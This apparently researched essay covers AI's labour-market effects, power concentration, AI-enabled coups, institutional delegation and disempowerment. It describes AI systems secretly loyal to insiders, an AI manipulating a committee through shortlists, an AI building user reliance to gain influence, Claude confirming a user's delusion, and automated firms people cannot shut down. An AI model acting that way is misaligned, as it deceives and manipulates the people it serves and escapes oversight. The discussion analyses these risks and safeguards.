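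A separate Goldman Sachs estimate is meant to include jobs that companies never created. International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that AI was reducing monthly job growth by about 25,000 where it replaced workers and adding about 9,000 where it helped them. The net reduction of 16,000 jobs a month is about three times the average number of announced AI layoffs.

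#### Young workers

The clearest signs of harm are among people at the start of their careers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) ranks occupations by how much their exposure to AI has grown. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by about 3% in the least exposed quarter. The number of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15% in the most exposed occupations.

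Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found a similar gap for workers aged 22 to 25. They attribute it mainly to reduced hiring and see no mass displacement across the economy, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*.

Other studies find smaller effects. Anthropic compared US employment data with records of how people use Claude at work and, according to City AM's *Anthropic*, found no significant rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in these occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, but this result was only marginally significant.

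Goldman Sachs studied more than 800 occupations in several countries and found that a 10% increase in exposure to AI was associated with annual employment growth only 0.1 percentage points lower in the United States, Canada and France. The effect on entry-level workers was larger, ranging from just over 0.2 points in the United States to more than 0.6 in Australia, according to Reporter.gr's *Η ΤΝ αλλάζει τα δεδομένα στην αγορά εργασίας*. Some industries have changed much more than the average. Employment in American call centres, for example, is 39% below its long-term trend.

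These studies compare occupations, so they cannot fully separate AI from other causes. Software companies, for example, might have hired fewer graduates after 2022 for reasons of their own. But the results fit what employers say. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) gives the main results:

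- 11% of companies that used AI had cut staff in the past year, almost the same as the 12% of companies that did not use it.
- 39% of companies that used AI had taken on more staff.
- Of the AI users that had cut staff, 9% said AI played an important part and another 24% said it played a minor one.
- Where AI did play a part, 47% of employers said inexperienced workers suffered more, and 9% said the opposite.

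Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also found few layoffs but less hiring in interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that two of the companies had eliminated a role and dismissed someone because of automation, while two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut outside contractors, many of them abroad, whose lost work would not appear in American employment figures. The companies were all Anthropic customers, so they may not be typical.

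#### From doing the work to supervising it

People who keep their jobs may have a different kind of influence over the work. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between 2023 and 2025 with executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where companies used generative AI, workers spent less time carrying out tasks and more time supervising them. Some customer service staff, for instance, went from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot's conversations.

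Supervision can be skilled and well paid, as in nuclear power stations, or it can mean checking machine-written text all day. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. Supervisors keep real influence only if they can understand what the AI is doing and have the time and authority to overrule it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these conditions will last, because they expect AI to work too quickly and on too large a scale for people to follow.

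The study is also some evidence that companies still have a choice despite competition. Companies used AI in very different ways, and employees had much freedom in how they used it. Armstrong and Shah conclude that management decisions strongly affect what happens to jobs. However, the interviews ended in 2025, when AI could do much less and companies had less to lose by keeping people in charge.

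## Could power concentrate in a few hands without a catastrophe?

Even if humans kept control of AI and the economy boomed, most people could lose their say to a small group, a shift called **power concentration**. In the past, this often took a conquest or a civil war. AI might make it possible with much less violence, because rulers have shared power partly out of need, and AI could remove that need.

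### Why rulers have needed their people

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced many of the rights of European citizens to their rulers' need for money and men to fight wars. Taking these by force was slow and could start a revolt, so rulers bargained with their subjects. Over the centuries they accepted parliaments, courts and eventually pensions in return for taxes and soldiers.

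The political scientist Margaret Levi looked at the same bargain from the tax collector's side in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She assumed that rulers take as much as they can, but collecting taxes is expensive if everyone tries to cheat. It is much cheaper if people pay more or less willingly, which they tend to do when they believe that others are paying too and that the ruler will keep promises. Even a greedy king can therefore benefit from having a parliament.

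Taxes gave people a say over spending, and also gave the state a selfish reason to build schools and roads and to run courts that protect property. As Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse*, a state that lives on taxes earns more when its people are productive.

Soldiers gained more when rulers needed more of them. In Drago and Laine's example from the ancient world, bronze made effective weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

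Officials and workers had a different kind of influence, because they could refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new German government under Wolfgang Kapp. Many civil servants would not carry out its orders, and workers across the country went on strike. The new government collapsed within days, although it had soldiers in the capital and the previous government had fled.

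None of this guaranteed good treatment, but it gave people something to bargain with. In Britain, for example, the threat of unrest helped them win the vote.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could end this dependence. They call the result the **intelligence curse**, after the "resource curse" that many economists believe affects countries rich in oil or minerals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

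1. States and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting.
2. AI becomes able to do almost all work better and more cheaply than people can. States and companies then earn their money from AI.
3. Spending on people's education, health and wages no longer pays for itself.
4. People without wages have little to bargain with. Surveillance and autonomous weapons also make a revolt less likely to succeed.
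5. A state that goes on spending heavily on its people may fall behind rivals that spend the money on AI.
6. Unless someone changes these incentives, powerful organisations stop investing in people, who must then rely on charity.

Drago and Laine argue that even if people always want human teachers, nurses and so on, as many claim they will, someone still has to pay for them. Parents without incomes cannot fund a school, and a government that gains nothing from educated workers may not want to.

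The opening premise is probably too strong. Drago and Laine themselves list other reasons why states came to treat people better, such as the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and the fact that richer societies can afford to help. Rich democracies also spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. But pensioners vote, so this example shows that political influence can protect people who have no economic value to the state, not that people with neither would be safe.

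The claim about competition depends on how rich AI makes a society. Suppose it costs 20% of today's output to give everyone a decent life. If output grew tenfold and the cost stayed the same, the share would fall to 2%, and a ruthless rival that spent nothing on this would gain only a small advantage. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would ease the competitive pressure but doubt that it would remove it, since greed and rivalry between states have no natural stopping point.

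One suggested warning sign is a growing share of government revenue coming from taxes on AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to dominate revenue in the same way, governments would have less financial reason to care whether their citizens prospered.

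### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Oil-funded states are the closest existing test of this argument. Political scientists call a country a **rentier state** if its government gets most of its income from a resource, usually sold abroad, that takes few of its people to produce. Such a government can keep taxes low, buy support and pay its army well. If the intelligence curse argument is right, oil money should make rulers less answerable to their people.

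Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the evidence and finds that oil makes autocracies last longer. Among countries under authoritarian rule in 1960, or at independence if that came later, none with high oil and gas income per person had successfully become democratic. Ross also cites a statistical summary of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy.

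Comparing countries with one another could mislead, because oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from 1800 onward. It found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. Among 53 resource-reliant countries, only eight showed the pattern that a resource curse would predict, while in 19, resource income and democracy rose together.

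Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. A few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Most of the years in the data predate this change.

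Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often, or five times as often when the threshold for significant oil income was set higher.

They also object to comparing oil countries only with their own pasts. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further in the same direction. The oil states were therefore falling behind, even though their gains, viewed alone, look like evidence against a curse.

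*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points compared with the general trend among oil producers.

The order of events fits the theory about money. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percentage points of national income after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not respond with more violence, either because they could not or chose not to. This is some of the best evidence available because the countries had shown no unusual trend before the peak, but some other event could have coincided with it. Even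 after the change, these countries were much less democratic than those without oil.

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny states that might not have survived as separate countries without oil, so counting each as a case of oil preserving autocracy exaggerates the pattern. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Indonesia, and they think oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

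The disagreement partly reflects how researchers measure oil wealth. Mexico is a major oil producer that became democratic, but its oil income per person is modest, so it does not contradict Ross's finding about the richest oil states. Oil also seems to be only one of many obstacles to democracy. By Andersen and Ross's rough calculation, it explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within the autocracies it affects.

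### What carries over from oil to AI

The oil evidence supports a narrower claim than the intelligence curse does. It suggests that rulers who are already unaccountable remain unaccountable longer if they don't need taxpayers. Ross finds no agreement that oil weakens existing democracies, and there are few oil-rich democracies to study.

Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. Its government saved much of its oil income in a fund now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine consider this path narrow, because few countries have institutions as good and nobody can build them quickly. Norway's example does suggest that countries which already have such institutions are in a much better position than the word "curse" implies.

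Autocracies also differ in how much their people benefit from the country's wealth. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had had one ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

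Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people in an autocracy with advanced AI. The ruler could return to repression once the threat had passed, and AI surveillance and drones might prevent such a threat from arising.

Who collects the money also matters. Oil began to hold back democracy only when governments took the profits away from foreign companies. Profits from AI go first to private companies, so a government might come to depend on a few firms instead of millions of taxpayers. Those firms would then have bargaining power like that of Tilly's taxpayers. Most countries have no leading AI company, and their governments might get little of the money without something like a token tax.

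The largest difference between oil and AI is that oil cannot do anyone's job. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and still lost power in 1979, after oil workers went on strike and the army stopped defending the government. Oil money meant he didn't have to rely on taxpayers, but he still needed workers and soldiers. AI could in principle replace both, so the historical cases may understate the danger.

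### Seizing power with AI

Under the intelligence curse, ordinary people could lose power without anyone planning it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could also deliberately use advanced AI to take over a state.

A coup normally needs many people to help, or at least to stand aside. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must keep the ministries running, and workers must not shut down the economy. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or warn its targets, which is why Kapp's government failed. If AI systems did these jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people. Thousands of copies of one system would also tend to behave alike, so they would be less likely than human soldiers to split over whether to obey an order.

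Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty:** A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys the leader personally and not the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** People inside an AI company train its systems to serve them covertly. The systems behave normally until the army and the ministries depend on them.
- **Exclusive access:** A small group has much more capable AI than anyone else, and uses it for planning, persuasion or hacking.

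These routes require AI that does what the plotters want. Better methods for making AI obedient would therefore not prevent a coup, and could make one easier. The risk depends on whom the AI obeys and what it will refuse to do.

A coup of this kind could be over in days and would break or at least evade the law. Power could also concentrate without anyone planning it, perhaps over decades and entirely legally. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson describes this as elites letting markets and competition continue, and everyone else losing power as a result. He thinks coups would concentrate power more extremely and finds them more worrying.

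A government might automate its army for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, with no thought of a coup. This could still make a coup easier for a later leader, because the soldiers who might have refused an order would already have been replaced.

Neither version needs a catastrophe, although the fear of one could make either more likely. Drago and Laine worry about proposals to keep AI safe by placing it under a single authority. They expect such plans to become popular after a serious attack or accident involving AI, and they note that governments rarely give back all of the powers they gain in a crisis. They would rather prevent disasters by other means, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that there is less reason to centralise. Their argument does not show that every central control is dangerous, because a rule that several countries or branches of government enforce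 together would concentrate much less power than one that a single office enforces.

### What could keep power spread out?

After AI took over people's work, citizens would still have votes, constitutional rights and property, which for many would include shares or a home. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large change in the source of government revenue. Drago and Laine reply that institutions last longer when powerful people benefit from them, and that powerful people's support for them would weaken over time. Both views could be right, since a constitution might last a generation while becoming less secure.

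Voters could also act while they have leverage. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI use while those governments still have an incentive to help their citizens. Davidson expects the gradual form of the problem to become easier to understand as it develops, and thinks people could use AI to help solve it. This is a good reason not to treat the curse as inevitable. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for a long time before they collapse, so workers may feel the least need to act when they have the most power, and an AI-enabled coup might come without warning.

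Competition between companies, countries and branches of government makes it harder for one group to take all the power. A president with loyal AI would find it harder to stage a coup if the courts, the legislature and the states had similarly capable AI. Drago and Laine expect power over AI to be divided among several actors. But rivalry among the powerful does not necessarily help anyone else. Medieval Europe had hundreds of competing lords, and most peasants still had little say in how they were governed. Pressure from rivals might even lead a government to cut spending on its people.

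AI could also strengthen democracy. Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests could fix many problems of oversight. It could read a thousand-page budget, find that it would close the user's local hospital, and explain how to object before the vote. Auditors could use AI to check every government contract instead of a small sample. People who no longer had to work would also have more time for politics.

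Human soldiers have often obeyed illegal orders. Developers could train military AI to refuse any order that breaks the constitution, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such rules, along with independent checks for secret loyalties. An army of these systems might be a better safeguard than a human one. However, human soldiers' reluctance to obey illegal orders exists without anyone having to design it. An AI army would have this safeguard only if the people in charge chose to include it and outsiders could check that it was still there.

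These protections are strongest in countries that already have free elections and independent courts. People in autocracies have fewer ways to demand them, and the oil evidence suggests they also have the most to fear from a ruler who no longer needs taxes.

### Would anyone stay in control?

Davidson's objection about the ownership of capital also applies to government. Most people could lose power without humanity as a whole losing it. If AI does what its users want, the people who run the leading states and companies, perhaps only a few dozen, would keep their positions. They could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to act on a warning.

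Competition might still push the few people in power to hand more and more control to AI, as it pushes rival companies and countries today. Davidson doubts that it would push them as far as losing power themselves, because a small number of people who deal with one another repeatedly can usually reach an agreement, especially if AI helps them negotiate and check that everyone complies. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

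That number comes from what Davidson calls very rough notes, in which he sketches how he could be wrong. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread over several rival blocs. Businesses do better if they let AI pursue its own ends some of the time, and people adopt beliefs that justify this. Customers come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. A shrinking minority keeps some control, but they too have to use the same systems to keep up. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected. It requires AI that is somewhat misaligned, or people who choose not to make it truthful. It is most plausible if power is still widely spread, because a small elite could coordinate more easily.

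If Davidson is right, the intelligence curse is a form of power concentration, not gradual disempowerment in the strict sense, where humans as a whole lose influence. A few people in charge could still reverse the change by sharing their wealth or restoring elections, and others could pressure them to do so, whereas there would be nobody to persuade if no human were in charge.

Work on alignment could prevent AI from taking control of humanity, but which humans AI serves would still depend on laws, ownership and who has access to the systems.

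Power concentration could still lead to a wider loss of control. In a democracy, members of parliament, judges, journalists and civil servants can notice when an AI system starts giving bad or self-serving advice. A ruler who had replaced them with AI would have few people to ask whether its advice was sound.

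## How could institutions pass from human to AI decision-making?

Officials could also hand an institution over to AI one task at a time, without any ruler planning it. Suppose a city planning office with a two-year backlog buys an AI system to check whether applications are complete. A year later the system also summarises each case, and the year after that it recommends a decision. Officers agree with nearly all of its recommendations, so the city gives each officer three times as many cases. As experienced officers retire, the city hires fewer trainees. Residents can still appeal to a committee, but the committee also reads the AI's summaries.

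Every step saves time or money, and applicants get quicker answers. After ten years, though, the people who sign the decisions no longer have time to make them, although nobody chose this outcome. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says more generally that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations can add up to a situation in which no human really decides anything.

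### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring this drift with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. The basic unit is the **decisive coalition**, a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would end this power. On a five-member board that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

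Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** Fewer people take part in the decision. If the board shrinks from five people to three because AI does the others' work, two people are enough to decide.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, which changes who belongs to the decisive groups.
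- **Agenda control:** AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

When AI systems are given votes, their power can grow faster than their number of seats. The table shows how the ten minimal coalitions on the five-member board change if AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
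| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI member removes six of the ten ways in which people could decide on their own. With two AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but they can decide without an AI vote only if all three agree. Even this may understate the change, because the AI members might be copies of one model, and two members who always vote together need only one ally to win. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models could, in effect, make decisions that millions of different people used to make.

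In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Everyone outside it could vote on everything and never affect a result. A human dictator would also fit this description, so whether people have lost out to AI depends on who is in the coalition as well as how concentrated decision-making is.

Boudreaux told RAND that such a state could be irreversible because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complex and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation, varying by area, in fields such as military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could return to human decision-making.

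Boudreaux's suggested warning signs include how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Override rates are hard to interpret alone, because planning officers might accept 99% of recommendations either because the recommendations are good or because they have only two minutes for each case. The city could find out which by mixing in some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers catch.

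### Free votes on a short list

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because AI can influence the result without casting a vote. Suppose a committee must choose among 20 possible sites for a hospital, and an AI system gives it a shortlist of three. If the system ignores the committee's preferences when picking sites, the committee's favourite has a 15% chance of being on the list. On average, the best site on the list would be about fifth in the committee's ranking of all 20.

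A system with its own aims could influence the decision much more. To get the committee's 18th choice selected, it could list that site with only the 19th and 20th. The committee would then vote for it, freely and perhaps unanimously, despite preferring 17 other sites.

The committee's right to reject the whole list gives it some protection. If it would rather build nothing than accept a site below its tenth choice, the system cannot get it to approve one. But a committee that accepts its tenth choice may not know that nine better sites were available, because it does not see the sites left off the list.

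Civil servants have always drawn up shortlists, and a good one saves a lot of work. If an AI system understood the committee's preferences and served them, it could list its top three sites every time and the committee would lose nothing. To check whether the shortlist is good, the committee could ask someone else for a second list or look at a few rejected sites chosen at random. In the worst case described above, the committee would prefer any rejected site to the three on the list, so looking at just one would reveal the problem.

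### When people stop checking

The right to overrule AI protects an institution only if people keep exercising that right. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI that can only talk. Oberman argues that reliance on the AI builds up over many exchanges, even though the person is free to ignore the advice in each one.

In the model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each exchange:

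ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.1 for η and 0.05 for δ, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 54% of the time after ten exchanges, and eventually about 67% of the time. If reliance never fades, that figure approaches 100%.

If developers reward an AI for approval in each exchange, getting a person to rely on it can become its best strategy, because influence now brings more influence later. Whether it does depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one of Oberman's examples, the AI's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A cap on the AI's influence limits how much control the person can lose, and frequent memory resets can remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure recovers what the person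 has already lost by following bad advice.

Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, as a good planning officer might.

Researchers have begun to look for similar problems in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person **situationally disempowered** to the extent that:

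1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. the person's value judgements do not reflect their own values;
3. the person's actions do not fit those values.

Under this definition, asking for help is not disempowering. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the skill mattered for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. For example, a driver who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

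A conversation rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

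Some users showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

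Moderate or severe potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The data come from a separate set of conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so the trend may reflect a change in who gave feedback or in how much they trusted AI. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any particular model. In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This fits Oberman's concern about rewarding approval, but it could also mean that some people like to defer.

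The main figures come from one company's consumer product in one week, and Claude models did the rating, although over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's. The study also measures effects on individuals, so it cannot show that any institution has lost control. Sharma and colleagues give an example of how such effects could lead to a loss of institutional control. Someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks AI to write a comment for a public consultation. If the comment misstates their view, the officials who read it are misinformed about what that person thinks.

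The same could happen in a legislature. Sharma and colleagues note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. This help could let a busy member explain a position more clearly, but it could also put words on the record that no member had thought through.

### Companies that cannot stop

A planning office might notice that it relied too much on AI and slow down. A company with competitors may find this harder. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, illustrates the problem with a story about a "production web":

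1. Technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions faster, and those that don't begin to fall behind.
2. Automated companies in mining, construction and other industries trade mainly with one another. They replace nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.
3. Goods become very cheap. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and it is hard to prove in court that they harm consumers.
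4. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.
5. People realise that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, but by then they depend on them too heavily to shut them down.
6. The companies use up farmland, water and other things that people need but machines do not, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells three versions of the story. In the first, companies automate management first, and in the second, they start with engineering. In the third, banks and regulators try to adapt, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. All three end the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one person stops to look in a shop window or someone else takes the lead. In the production web, competition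 keeps pushing the process toward the same outcome, so fixing or shutting down one company would not stop it.

The story begins with social change and ends in physical catastrophe, and the earlier steps are easier to believe than the last. In the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one commenter doubts that this kind of failure is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what they intend. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders would presumably warn them before it ruined the water supply and spend the profits as they wished.

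Competition could weaken this safeguard even if the AI is obedient. A board might tell its automated chief executive to consult it less often, because meetings slow the company down. Every board might prefer a slower pace, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The boards would need an agreement or a law that also bound their rivals, and AI that was good at negotiation might help them reach one. The story therefore depends as much on a failure to cooperate as on badly designed AI.

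Most public institutions face less competitive pressure of this kind. A court does not lose cases to a faster court, and a parliament can require its members to vote in person. Backlogs and tight budgets still push courts and ministries towards AI, but a government can relieve both by spending more.

### Does AI destroy public institutions?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) think the danger to public institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press is much more immediate. In their account, these institutions can adapt and remain legitimate because the people within them cooperate, explain their decisions and answer for them. Everyday dealings between colleagues also expose people to other views and let them challenge how things are done.

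Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages these qualities by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decision-making and isolating people from one another. In the planning office, officers who only approve the AI's recommendations would lose the knowledge they need to question them. The AI would settle cases that colleagues used to argue about, and a junior officer would ask the software for help instead of a colleague.

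*How AI Destroys Institutions* calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, the paper argues that AI mostly does this damage while working as intended, so preventing misuse would not be enough. Its closing passage, as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), is less absolute than the title and says that institutions will dissolve "without rules" to limit the spread of AI. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but thinks its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind of AI.

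Two cases from 2025 support part of the argument but also show that it is overstated. That July, the US federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating, that an intern had used ChatGPT on one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, on the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

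In both cases, AI had cut short the process of reaching a decision and done work that trains young lawyers. But lawyers spotted the errors, the judges withdrew the rulings, and a senator demanded an explanation. The courts could still correct themselves, though this would have been harder if the lawyers and judges had all relied on the same AI system and none of them had read the drafts closely.

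The other case is more encouraging. In May 2025 the British government reported that Consult, an AI tool built by its own staff, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials did. The government estimated that wider use could save officials about 75,000 days of work a year.

A tool like this could make a government more accountable as well as faster, because ministers could no longer say that there were too many responses to consider. It also has some influence over the agenda, since it affects which public concerns ministers hear about. The Scottish officials could judge its work because they had done the same analysis themselves. If a government stopped making such comparisons to save more time, it might not notice if a later version tended to drop unusual opinions.

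Hartzog and Silbey's description of current AI as a death sentence therefore seems too strong, at least where people still check its work. Their argument applies better to courts than to sorting consultation responses, because people who lose a case are owed reasons from someone who has considered it. In administrative work, the effect of AI depends largely on whether officials use the time they save to think harder about difficult cases or to process more cases.

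### Better decisions and the power to take them back

Institutions might hand decisions to AI systems if the systems make better ones than officials do. Many parliaments already delegate for this reason, letting an independent central bank set interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case for AI-powered "choice engines", which could help consumers overcome poor information and their own biases while leaving them free to choose. It warns that these systems might be biased too.

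If AI judged planning applications more accurately and consistently than tired officers with a backlog, refusing to use it would harm applicants. But good decisions now do not show that the arrangement is safe. Safety also depends on whether the arrangement is revocable, meaning that people can take the decisions back if the AI starts to decide badly or if they change their minds about what they want. Delegation to a central bank is revocable because a parliament can change the bank's mandate, and outside economists can tell when its policy is failing.

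Being able to return to human decisions matters even when AI makes fewer mistakes, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the planning office handles 10,000 applications a year. Officers would get 800 wrong and AI gets 300 wrong, so the city avoids 500 mistakes a year by using AI. Then a software update raises the AI's mistakes to 2,000 a year, which is 1,200 more than the officers would make. If the city can return to human decisions within a month, the update leads to about 100 more mistakes than officers would have made. If the city needs four years to hire and train new officers, there are 4,800 more, which cancels almost ten years of the earlier benefit.

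The city could protect itself by having officers decide 5% of applications without AI. This would keep a group of officers in practice who could train others, and it would give the city a standard for judging the AI's decisions. At the officers' usual error rate, it would also cause about 25 mistakes a year that AI would have avoided, so the city would owe the affected applicants an easy way to appeal.

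People can stay in control without understanding every decision. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A city council that cannot check each planning decision may still control how much housing the city builds, but only if it can see what gets built, change its goals and make the planning office follow them.

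The legal right to switch an AI system off is therefore only part of what an institution needs. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* contrasts AI agents with a US president, whom voters can remove for taking too many risks. People also need to know what an AI system did and why before they can judge whether they would have agreed to it. Who can revoke the delegation also matters, because a system that only a president can switch off may leave power with very few people.

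Institutions do not always need to be able to take authority back from an AI system quickly. Central banks are useful partly because a government cannot overrule them the week before an election, and courts protect unpopular people because a majority cannot easily dismiss the judges. A legislature could give an AI system similar independence for a fixed term, say five years, after which it would end unless members voted to renew it. Members would have a real choice only if the legislature had kept enough trained people to do the work without AI.

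## Can AI change culture, and who would steer the change?

A legislature that can vote to end an AI system's term will do so only if its members and their voters want to, and their culture largely shapes what they want. AI already writes some of what people read and chooses much of what they see. If it also changed what people valued, they might keep every legal right to take decisions back from AI but never want to use it.

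### How culture evolves

Many researchers study cultural change as a kind of evolution. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three processes involved. A bread recipe can illustrate them. One baker adds seeds to the dough, so the town now has two kinds of bread (**variation**). Apprentices learn the new recipe, sometimes with mistakes (**transmission**). Customers prefer the new bread, so more bakers adopt the recipe (**selection**). After many rounds, the town may eat very different bread without anyone having planned the change.

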